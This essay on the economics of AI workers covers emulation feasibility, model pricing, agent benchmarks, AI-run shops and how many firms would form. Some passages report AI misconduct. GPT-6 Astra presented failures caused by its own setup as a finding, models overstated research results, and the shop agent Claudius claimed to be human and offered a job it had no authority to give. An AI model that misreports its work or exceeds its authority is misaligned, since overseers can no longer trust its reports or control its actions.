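In The Age of Em, Hanson assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. "Halfway" has no agreed measure, and counting fully automated occupations gives a lower figure than counting the tasks AI can do. But AI agents already do a good deal of paid work, while nobody has emulated a mouse, so AI is now very likely to pass the halfway point before emulations arrive.

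Hanson remains more cautious about AI than many forecasters. In an interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years, much sooner than his earlier estimate of two to four centuries. He also discussed why success at chess and on routine benchmarks is a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. The interview predates the models of 2026, which make even 60 to 90 years look long.

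Brain researchers have made progress with flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, so researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated fly more directly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier simulation by the company Eon Systems, in which 139,255 model neurons made a virtual fly walk and groom itself, though the fly could not form memories.

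The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault warns against calling such demonstrations uploads. A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but leaves out how strong each connection is, how long its signals take and many properties of the neurons. Mineault also points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals. Success with flies is therefore weak evidence that the same method would reproduce a human worker such as a lawyer.

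Lifelike movement is weak evidence too. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports that his team connected the wiring of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one because the trained network had learned to produce the walking, whatever brain it was attached to.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI models). They had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity.

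A shortage of data limits brain emulation more than a shortage of computers does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) notes that nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, even a worm's. It suggests that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within the decade. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

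Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human brain emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first one to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. This would be a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, in which owners search the world for the best lawyer and copy her. A generic emulation would have no legal career, so somebody would have to train it first, as they would an AI model.

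An emulation also needs the right rules for how its connections change as it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that most simulations leave these changes out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short even for one of Hanson's hour-long spurs. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might still resemble the original person but learn differently and have a somewhat different personality, like someone who had taken a drug for a long time. Even perfect copies of that emulation would keep the errors made in turning the person into software.

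The same essay estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the GPUs that AI companies used in 2023, largely because the state of every connection must be kept in fast memory. If 20,000 of them rented for $2 an hour each, the emulation's hardware would cost $40,000 an hour. The price of computing would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 to bring that down to $40, which would take about 20 years if prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model. Emulations might then enter an economy where AI models had already lowered the price of most office work. They would need jobs that they could do better than the models, or jobs where customers wanted a mind that came from a human.

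### Who sets the price of a model's work?

When the lawyers' copies competed, their pay fell until the last willing lawyer stopped copying herself. With an AI model, the developer sets the price of the work. Anything the developer charges above the cost of hardware and training is profit, which replaces the extra payoff in Hanson's wage formula. How much it can charge depends on what else the customer could use.

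Suppose a freely available model checks a contract for $2, the cost of running it, and makes a serious mistake in one contract out of 50. A private model costs the same to run but makes such a mistake in one out of 100. If each mistake costs the client $300, the expected loss per contract is $6 with the free model and $3 with the private one. The client will therefore pay up to $5 per contract for the private model, which leaves its developer a profit of up to $3. If the free model becomes equally accurate, that profit disappears.

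Competition between private developers can lower prices without bringing them down to the cost of running the models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the prices of its top models from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below its predecessor's. Two companies can match each other's prices like this and both keep a wide margin, even if they appear to be competing.

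Having more sellers does not help buyers much if they all sell the same developer's model. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same standard price from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Similarly, an employer who could hire the same worker through four agencies would gain little if that worker set the rate for all of them.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, put a stronger limit on prices. Many companies can run the same model, so if one company charges far more than the model costs to run, customers can switch to another or run the model themselves. The strength of this limit depends on how good open-weight models are compared with private ones.

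In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November, and the gap will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out.

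Other measurements suggest the true gap may be longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

A delay of a few months matters less for some jobs than for others. If a model from last summer can already sort invoices without errors, a newer one would add little, and the price of sorting invoices should fall close to the cost of running the older model. But a bank defending its network against attackers may pay a great deal to avoid being three months behind. Interconnects predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, which fits this pattern. Private developers would then earn their largest margins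 on difficult work, and only while they stayed ahead.

Mozilla found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about 60 times less after 45 months, roughly a threefold fall each year. Lukic and colleagues had estimated that the cost of using AI fell about tenfold a year. Over three years, prices would be 27 times lower at the first rate and 1,000 times lower at the second, a large enough difference to decide whether some AI firms would be profitable.

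Open weights cannot make computing cheap if chips are scarce. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Prices can therefore rise even when anyone may download the model.

Better models could make the chip shortage worse, because firms would bid more for every chip. As with emulations, most of the money would then go to the owners of the hardware.

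If every firm can rent equally good workers, a firm needs some other advantage over its rivals. Patel expects that advantage to be intellectual property. General Motors could hire engineers as skilled as Tesla's, or create copies with the same skills, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

### Workers that the owner can withhold

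Some firms cannot rent the best worker at any price. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to customers it has verified. A small security company that fails to qualify has to use Fable to compete with rivals that have access to Mythos.

A new release can also change a model's restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the cheaper Astra came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI said might hamper some legitimate security testing. The safeguards may well prevent serious harm, but for a firm built on such testing, the effect would be like its staff suddenly refusing to do part of their job.

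A firm that rents a model can also lose access to it, because the firm does not have the file. TrustList reports that Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. After that, a firm that depends on it may have to switch to a successor and recheck all its procedures. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it as long as it has suitable hardware.

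A developer may also keep its best model for its own businesses and rent an older one to other firms, if it could earn more that way. Raschka notes that his comparison covers only public models and that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

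## Can today's AI agents fill a job or run a business?

The price of a model's work matters only if the model can do the work. Researchers have tested agents on single tasks, on the varied work of a job and on running small businesses, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. An agent that edits videos well might still be unable to hold an editor's job, which includes finding out what a client wants and noticing when a project is going wrong. An agent that could hold that job might still be unable to run the company without bankrupting it.

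### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test made from projects that freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers gathered 550 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

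In one project, the client supplies a recorded voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, the client sends a scanned plan, measurements and photographs, and wants a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent gets the same instructions and files the freelancer got. Three experts then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

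When the test came out, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved missing or unfinished parts, such as a video that stopped early. Some agents drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
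| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results, from the summer of 2026, come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, therefore covered only those 218 projects. It would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

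Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back. A real firm could provide all of this, so the newer scores are a better measure of what the models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, which would probably score higher.

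A low pass rate can make cheap work expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, 100 projects would have cost $15,000 and produced about 16 that a client would accept. That is roughly $950 per accepted project, more than the freelancers' average price. The actual cost would be lower because most projects finished under the limit, but somebody would also have to review all 100 to find the good ones.

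AI models were bad at judging whether work was good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as human experts did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts had passed 6.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI critic did improve the agents' work before they handed it in. But the unreliable final judgments matter for Patel's firm, where AI managers would check the AI staff's work.

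Current models still fail many harder professional tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested them in November on areas such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. They chose areas where they expected advanced AI to earn the most and made the test hard enough to leave room for progress, so the score doesn't measure how much ordinary office work AI can do.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

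METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It pays people to do each task, has an agent try the same task six times, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the human's time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

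By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. On 20 November, the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

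A week-long task, as METR measures it, is different from a week in a job. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so they work at the speed of a new employee or an outside contractor. Someone who has worked on the same software for three years might need only a day. METR's original tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs require dealing with other people, and the results are harder to check.

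The November update included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Outside software, how long a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a firm would learn little about which of its staff a model could replace from how long their tasks took.

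*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of estimates of agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. One set is based on benchmark scores, and the other on figures from OpenAI and Google about how agents perform inside those companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so a model credited with 33-hour tasks would manage one-hour tasks at OpenAI. Part of this gap probably arises because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, which colleagues' requests often lack. METR's measurements can therefore be accurate for its own tasks and still badly overstate what agents would do for an employer.

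### The work of a whole job

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could replace its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the necessary background information and use the right tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

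In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, saw many of Epoch's charts but still made one so crowded that it was hard to read.

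GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake while running a small experiment on other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it. A firm that relied on GPT-6 Astra for research would need someone to check how it set up each experiment.

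In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But the results understate how much of Epoch's work agents do. Epoch had dropped a charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the work.

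Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI can do a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out any project where the freelancer has to deal with the client directly, so it does not test whether an AI designer can find out what a client means by "modern".

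Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He added that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. His praise is compatible with Epoch's verdict, because a model can be an expert at most of the tasks in a job and still need someone to do the rest. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would have to do every task.

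### Agents at work in AI companies

AI companies should be among the first to replace their staff, because they do much of their work in software and can use new models before anyone else. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern". The system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to release.

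OpenAI gave more detailed figures in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded 79% of the time when checking on the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference, the process of running a trained model. A research team staffed by copies of these agents would be good at noticing failed training runs but would struggle with some of the engineering needed to use the finished model.

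Google DeepMind published similar findings in October 2026, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An engineer can steer a change without typing any code, for example by explaining what she wants, rejecting the first attempt and approving the second.

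When 88% of changes need human help, the time people have available can limit what a copied workforce produces. Suppose an engineer spends half an hour on each change that needs her. She can handle 16 in an eight-hour day, so her team can finish about 18 changes a day, including the few that agents complete alone. Adding another thousand agents would not raise that number. If agents improved until only 44% of changes needed her, the team could finish about 36 a day. It could also finish more if she spent less time on each change, so a firm would want to know both how many changes need a human and how long each one takes.

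Inventing something new was harder. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments trying to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

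Other evidence suggests that large teams of agents can already do a lot of useful work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that early users gave the model every practical task they could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens. They found that it could choose and train other models, find faults in whole software systems, direct teams of agents, some of which ran on different models, and keep track of a single project over billions of tokens. They estimated that it cost less than $6 an hour and called it a fully capable AI engineer.

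Some AI researchers now run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen. At $6 an hour, that would pay for about 160 agents working round the clock, although some researchers may prefer fewer agents that think for longer. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Latent.Space's account comes from enthusiastic users who did not count how often the model failed or compare it with a human engineer. The spending is better evidence that large teams of agents are useful, since a company would be unlikely to keep paying for them otherwise. But the agents in these cases work for human researchers, who can choose jobs that suit the agents. One person directing 160 agents may do the work of a department. That would change the economy a great deal, but it is still some way from Patel's firm,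 where the agents would also choose the projects.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment. In the first phase, which lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

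For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a stock list showing what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London. By December 2025, few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but Claudius could usually meet the terms it offered.

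Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. Customers had also tired of repeatedly asking Claudius for discounts, which made its job easier.

Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each lost the shop the full price of an item. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite Cash. An agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise was more successful, partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to sell food and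 drinks.

After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. The agents were also easy to fool. During a vote on the chief executive's name, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius accepted this and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

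People also checked every purchase, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Robots or ordinary suppliers could take over the physical work. The people who rescued the agents from bad decisions would be harder to replace, because they had to notice problems that the agents had missed.

These results are a year old and are weak evidence of how well Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would run a shop, but they still show what goes wrong when customers can argue with the owner. IntuitionLabs describes other tests by Andon Labs, in which models ran a simulated vending business and a radio station. Simulations are easy to repeat, but their customers may be less inventive than real ones. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

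More ambitious trials have begun. In November 2026, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, one of several challenges listed in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A convincing test would have to run for months, subtract computing costs from the profits and record every time a person stepped in.

### What copying adds

Extra copies help most with tasks that an agent sometimes gets right. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed another third, and its results on the rest varied between attempts. If each attempt at those variable tasks had an even chance of success, a single copy would complete about half of all the tasks. If ten copies tried every task independently, at least one would almost always succeed at each variable task. A firm could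 then complete about two thirds of the total, provided it could tell which attempts had worked. A thousand copies would do hardly any better, because they would all fail the same third.

One such failure can hold up a whole job. A software bookkeeper might do everything well except settle disputes with suppliers over missing invoices. A thousand copies of it would leave a thousand sets of accounts unfinished. If a person could settle each dispute in five minutes, settling all thousand would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's work. The firm would still need far fewer bookkeepers than before, but those it kept would spend their time settling these disputes.

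Having copies supervise one another does not solve this if they miss the same things. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius, the shopkeeper, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, both liked the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Anthropic noted that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

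Copying also spreads corrections. If Anthropic had owned a thousand shops, it could have given every AI shopkeeper the price-checking rule on the same day. A chain with human shopkeepers would have had to train a thousand people, some of whom might have forgotten the rule. Some faults would take longer to fix, because the developer would have to retrain the model.

Running many copies can also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose an AI shopkeeper mishandles one order in 1,000, and each copy runs a shop that takes ten orders a day. In a single shop, the mistake would happen about once every three months, and the owner might dismiss it as bad luck. Across a thousand shops it would happen ten times a day, and the owner could soon work out what the cases had in common, though customers would suffer from the fault until it was fixed. A faulty correction would spread as fast as a good one,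 so a careful owner would test each correction in a few shops first.

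## Would there be more new firms or fewer?

If copies of one AI shopkeeper ran a thousand shops, the shops could belong to a thousand small companies or to one large one. Customers might not notice the difference, but the first arrangement would create a thousand new firms instead of one.

The forecasters do not say how many firms would start each year. Hanson's chapter-by-chapter summary of *The Age of Em* covers the size of firms, their market shares and the speed of growth, but not the rate at which new firms would form. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines 100 companies led by copies of Elon Musk, and also a conglomerate that takes over the whole economy, but he gives no rate for either case.

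Their premises still limit the possible answers. Leaving mergers aside, the founding rate equals the share of firms that close each year plus the growth rate of the number of firms. If 8% of a town's restaurants close in a year and the town still ends up with 2% more restaurants, the founding rate was 10%. Copied workers could raise that rate only by making firms close more often or by making the number of firms grow faster.

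### How much cheaper would entry be?

A founder with copied workers would not have to search for staff or train them. Suppose opening a small engineering firm costs $1 million, of which $400,000 goes on finding, hiring and training engineers. If copying cuts that $400,000 by 90%, to $40,000, the total falls by 36%, to $640,000. Even if copying eliminated this expense, the total would fall by only 40%, because the other $600,000 would stay the same.

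The saving would vary widely between industries. With the same 90% cut in staff costs, entry would cost 72% less for a consultancy that spent 80% of its entry cost on staff, but 4.5% less for a chip factory that spent 5%.

The founder still has to pay for premises, equipment and the computing that runs the copies. A bank or clinic needs a licence, which may take officials months to approve. A new firm also has to win customers who have never heard of it, perhaps against rivals with years of data on what those customers want. Computing and winning customers could cost more as staffing gets cheaper, because more founders would be competing for the same chips and customers.

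In a common textbook model, similar firms divide up customers with different tastes, and new firms enter until profits just cover the cost of entry. The number of firms is then inversely proportional to the square root of that cost. A 36% fall in the cost therefore raises the number of firms by 25% (1/√0.64 = 1.25), so a city that supported 20 engineering firms could support 25.

But founders need to start those five extra firms only once. After that, the founding rate falls back to the closure rate, unless entry keeps getting cheaper or firms close more often. Firms probably will close more often, since founders with less to lose can try riskier ideas.

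Patel's strongest argument for more new firms is that an investor could copy a proven team into many ventures. He imagines 100 copies of Musk, each starting a hardware company in a different industry with $100 million. The copies might cost little to make, but the seed money would total $10 billion.

These 100 firms might not be independent, either. One investor could own them all but register each separately, so that a failed battery maker would not bankrupt a successful carmaker. Official records would then show 100 new firms, even though one investor controlled them all.

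### Coase and the cost of coordination

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms grow where organising work internally costs less than buying it in the market. An employer has to supervise the work, while a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and check the result.

Coase's theory predicts larger firms only if AI makes coordination inside firms cheaper than dealing with other firms. Suppose a bakery needs cakes delivered, and each trip costs $15 whoever drives. The bakery would spend another $5 dealing with an outside courier or $7 supervising its own driver, so it uses the courier. If AI cuts the cost of supervision to $1, the bakery saves money by making its own deliveries and becomes a larger firm. But if AI also cuts the cost of dealing with couriers to 50 cents, the courier is cheaper again.

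Patel emphasises savings inside firms, where copies of one manager could exchange information very efficiently. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, point to savings between firms, because AI agents can lower the cost of searching for suppliers, communicating with them and agreeing contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are hard to compare.

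*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) argues that the savings between firms could break up large companies in some industries. When a business combines many pieces of software, its engineers may have to connect every piece to every other, which takes up to 190 connections for 20 pieces and 4,950 for 100. If all the suppliers use one shared standard, each piece needs only one connection, so 100 pieces need 100. A company could then buy small tasks from many specialists instead of keeping its own staff for them.

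They expect this mainly in fields such as medicine, law and software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A tax specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with the rules over hundreds of clients, while an ordinary company bears it alone. They expect less of it, or even larger firms, where knowledge is stable or production needs a lot of capital.

Their prediction also depends on the work being cheap to check. If ten suppliers help process an insurance claim and the customer gets the wrong payment, somebody has to find out which supplier made the mistake. Klein and Wieczorek accept that large firms would regain their advantage if such checks became much harder with each extra supplier, or if one company gained control of the shared standard. One test they propose is whether the cost of adding a supplier stays roughly constant as the number of suppliers grows. They founded a company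 that builds this kind of infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

### Why an existing firm might get there first

An existing firm can copy its best team into a new market without founding a new company. It may also already have assets that a newcomer would have to buy or build. In the engineering example, suppose an established firm has data, software and a reputation that would cost a newcomer $300,000. Without copying, entering the market would cost the newcomer $1 million and the established firm $700,000. With copied staff, it would cost the newcomer $640,000 and the established firm $340,000. The gap is still $300,000, but the newcomer's cost rises from about 1.4 times its rival's to almost twice. The established firm could also open offices in 30 cities at once, with copies of its best engineers in each.

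Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that many limits on the size of firms come from human workers. People can explain only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so managers have to supervise them. AI agents could share information almost instantly, and their designers could try to train them not to shirk. The agents' work would also produce data for improving them, and the firm could copy each improvement to every agent.

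Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge or split. As it becomes cheaper to maintain many different abilities, the economy can change suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the model is right, a steady founding rate today is weak evidence that small firms will still be common once agents improve.

The number of new firms depends largely on who can hire the proven team. If a clan of emulations rents its members to anyone, a newcomer can employ the same engineers as the established firm. But if the established firm has trained its own AI engineers and keeps their files private, only that firm can copy them. New firms therefore have the best prospects in these forecasts where skilled workers are for hire and the remaining costs of entry are low.

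### Would there be only one firm?

Patel asks why a company would pay another firm's markup if it could copy the workers it needed, and why other firms would exist at all. His answer comes from Branwen, who argued in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that planning inside a firm needs an outside check. Planners can compare thousands of options quickly but may aim at the wrong result. Profit and loss provide a slower check that does not depend on the planners' assumptions.

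Bankruptcy is a crude check on a firm's decisions. Branwen describes a business that makes millions or billions of decisions and learns only whether it has gone bankrupt. If it fails, the owner does not know whether the cause was a bad accountant, a poor location or a war. But when a firm keeps losing money because its managers have misunderstood what customers want, bankruptcy does stop the losses.

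Suppose a giant conglomerate makes its own lorries for $50,000 each. If independent firms sell similar lorries for $40,000, the conglomerate can see that its factory is wasting money. But if it has bought or driven out every other lorry maker, its planners have to estimate what an efficient factory would spend on each lorry, and they may be wrong for years.

Patel's answer explains why a single giant firm might become inefficient, but it gives less reason to think that no such firm could form. A company without rivals can waste a great deal before it goes bankrupt. Two or three independent lorry makers might also be enough to reveal the waste, so the argument is compatible with a few enormous firms. Patel expects firms to become much larger, though he does not think that one must take over.

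He also suggests that a large firm might give more capital and computing to its successful departments and less to the others. New departments would then do some of the work that new firms do now. A company could test 1,000 business ideas this way without founding a new firm.

Hanson expects larger firms with higher market shares, but not one giant firm. If the average share in a market rises from 10% to 20%, the number of firms falls from ten to five. The total number of firms could still increase. If the workforce grew 1,000-fold and the average firm had 100 times as many workers, there would be ten times as many firms. The additional firms would have to serve new cities or new kinds of customer, however, and Hanson expects less product variety, which would leave fewer niches.

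### Workers who leave to start a rival

Some firms begin when skilled workers leave an employer. The "Traitorous Eight", one of the teams Patel would like to copy, left William Shockley's semiconductor company in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. If they had been AI models, Shockley could have owned them and stopped them from leaving.

*Firm Dynamics and Labor Flows via Heterogeneous Agents* (Axtell 2017) describes a simulation in which workers keep leaving firms to start new ones. It has 120 million workers, about as many as worked in the American private sector. They produce more in teams than alone, but they value leisure as well as income. Each worker decides how hard to work and whether to stay, join another firm, or start one.

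In a small worked example, team members share their output equally. When a seventh member joins and does no work, everyone else's share shrinks. The hardest worker then leaves because she would be better off alone. In the full simulation, this kind of problem eventually breaks up large firms, while new ones keep forming even without a recession or new invention.

If AI workers did not shirk and could not resign, this source of new firms would disappear. Emulations who owned themselves could still leave, although a clan with shares in their employer might discourage them. Axtell's simulation reproduces many patterns in American data, but that does not prove that shirking causes most real departures. People also leave because their employer rejects their idea or they want to run their own business.

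### Foundings per year and per doubling

A founding rate of 10% a year means something different in an economy that doubles every month than in one that grows about 3% a year and so doubles every 23 years. In the slower economy, about 2.3 firms start for every existing firm during each doubling. To match that ratio, founders in the faster economy would have to start about 2.3 firms for every existing one each month.

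| Time for the economy to double | Foundings per existing firm in each doubling, at 10% a year | Yearly founding rate needed for 2.3 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 2.3 | 10% |
| 18 months | 0.15 | 153% |
| 1 month | 0.008 | 2,760% |

The 18-month doubling comes from Hanson's growth model and the monthly one from his book. If the founding rate stayed at 10% a year while the economy doubled monthly, one new firm would start for every 120 existing firms during each doubling. After a year, the economy would be 4,096 times as large, but there would be at most 10% more firms, so the average firm would produce about 3,700 times as much. A normal annual founding rate would therefore mean that almost all growth took place inside existing firms.

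Hanson also expects the typical emulation to run 1,000 times as fast as a human, so a month would feel like about 83 years. At 2.3 foundings per existing firm each month, the rate would be only about 2.8% per year as the workers experienced it, much lower than 10%. But emulations could not speed up everything a new firm needs. If a founder waited three weeks for a factory to finish her equipment, the wait would feel like nearly 58 years.

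The yearly rate matters most to the courts, registrars and suppliers that deal with these firms. The number per doubling better indicates whether new or established firms are producing the growth.

### How many firms start now?

The American founding rate depends on what counts as a firm. FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, a table of Census Bureau estimates, implies that applications filed in 2025 will lead to about 349,000 new employers within a year of filing. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* reports that the country had 5.58 million employers with fewer than 500 workers in 2023. Larger firms are too few to change the total much, so these figures give a founding rate of about 6% a year for employers.

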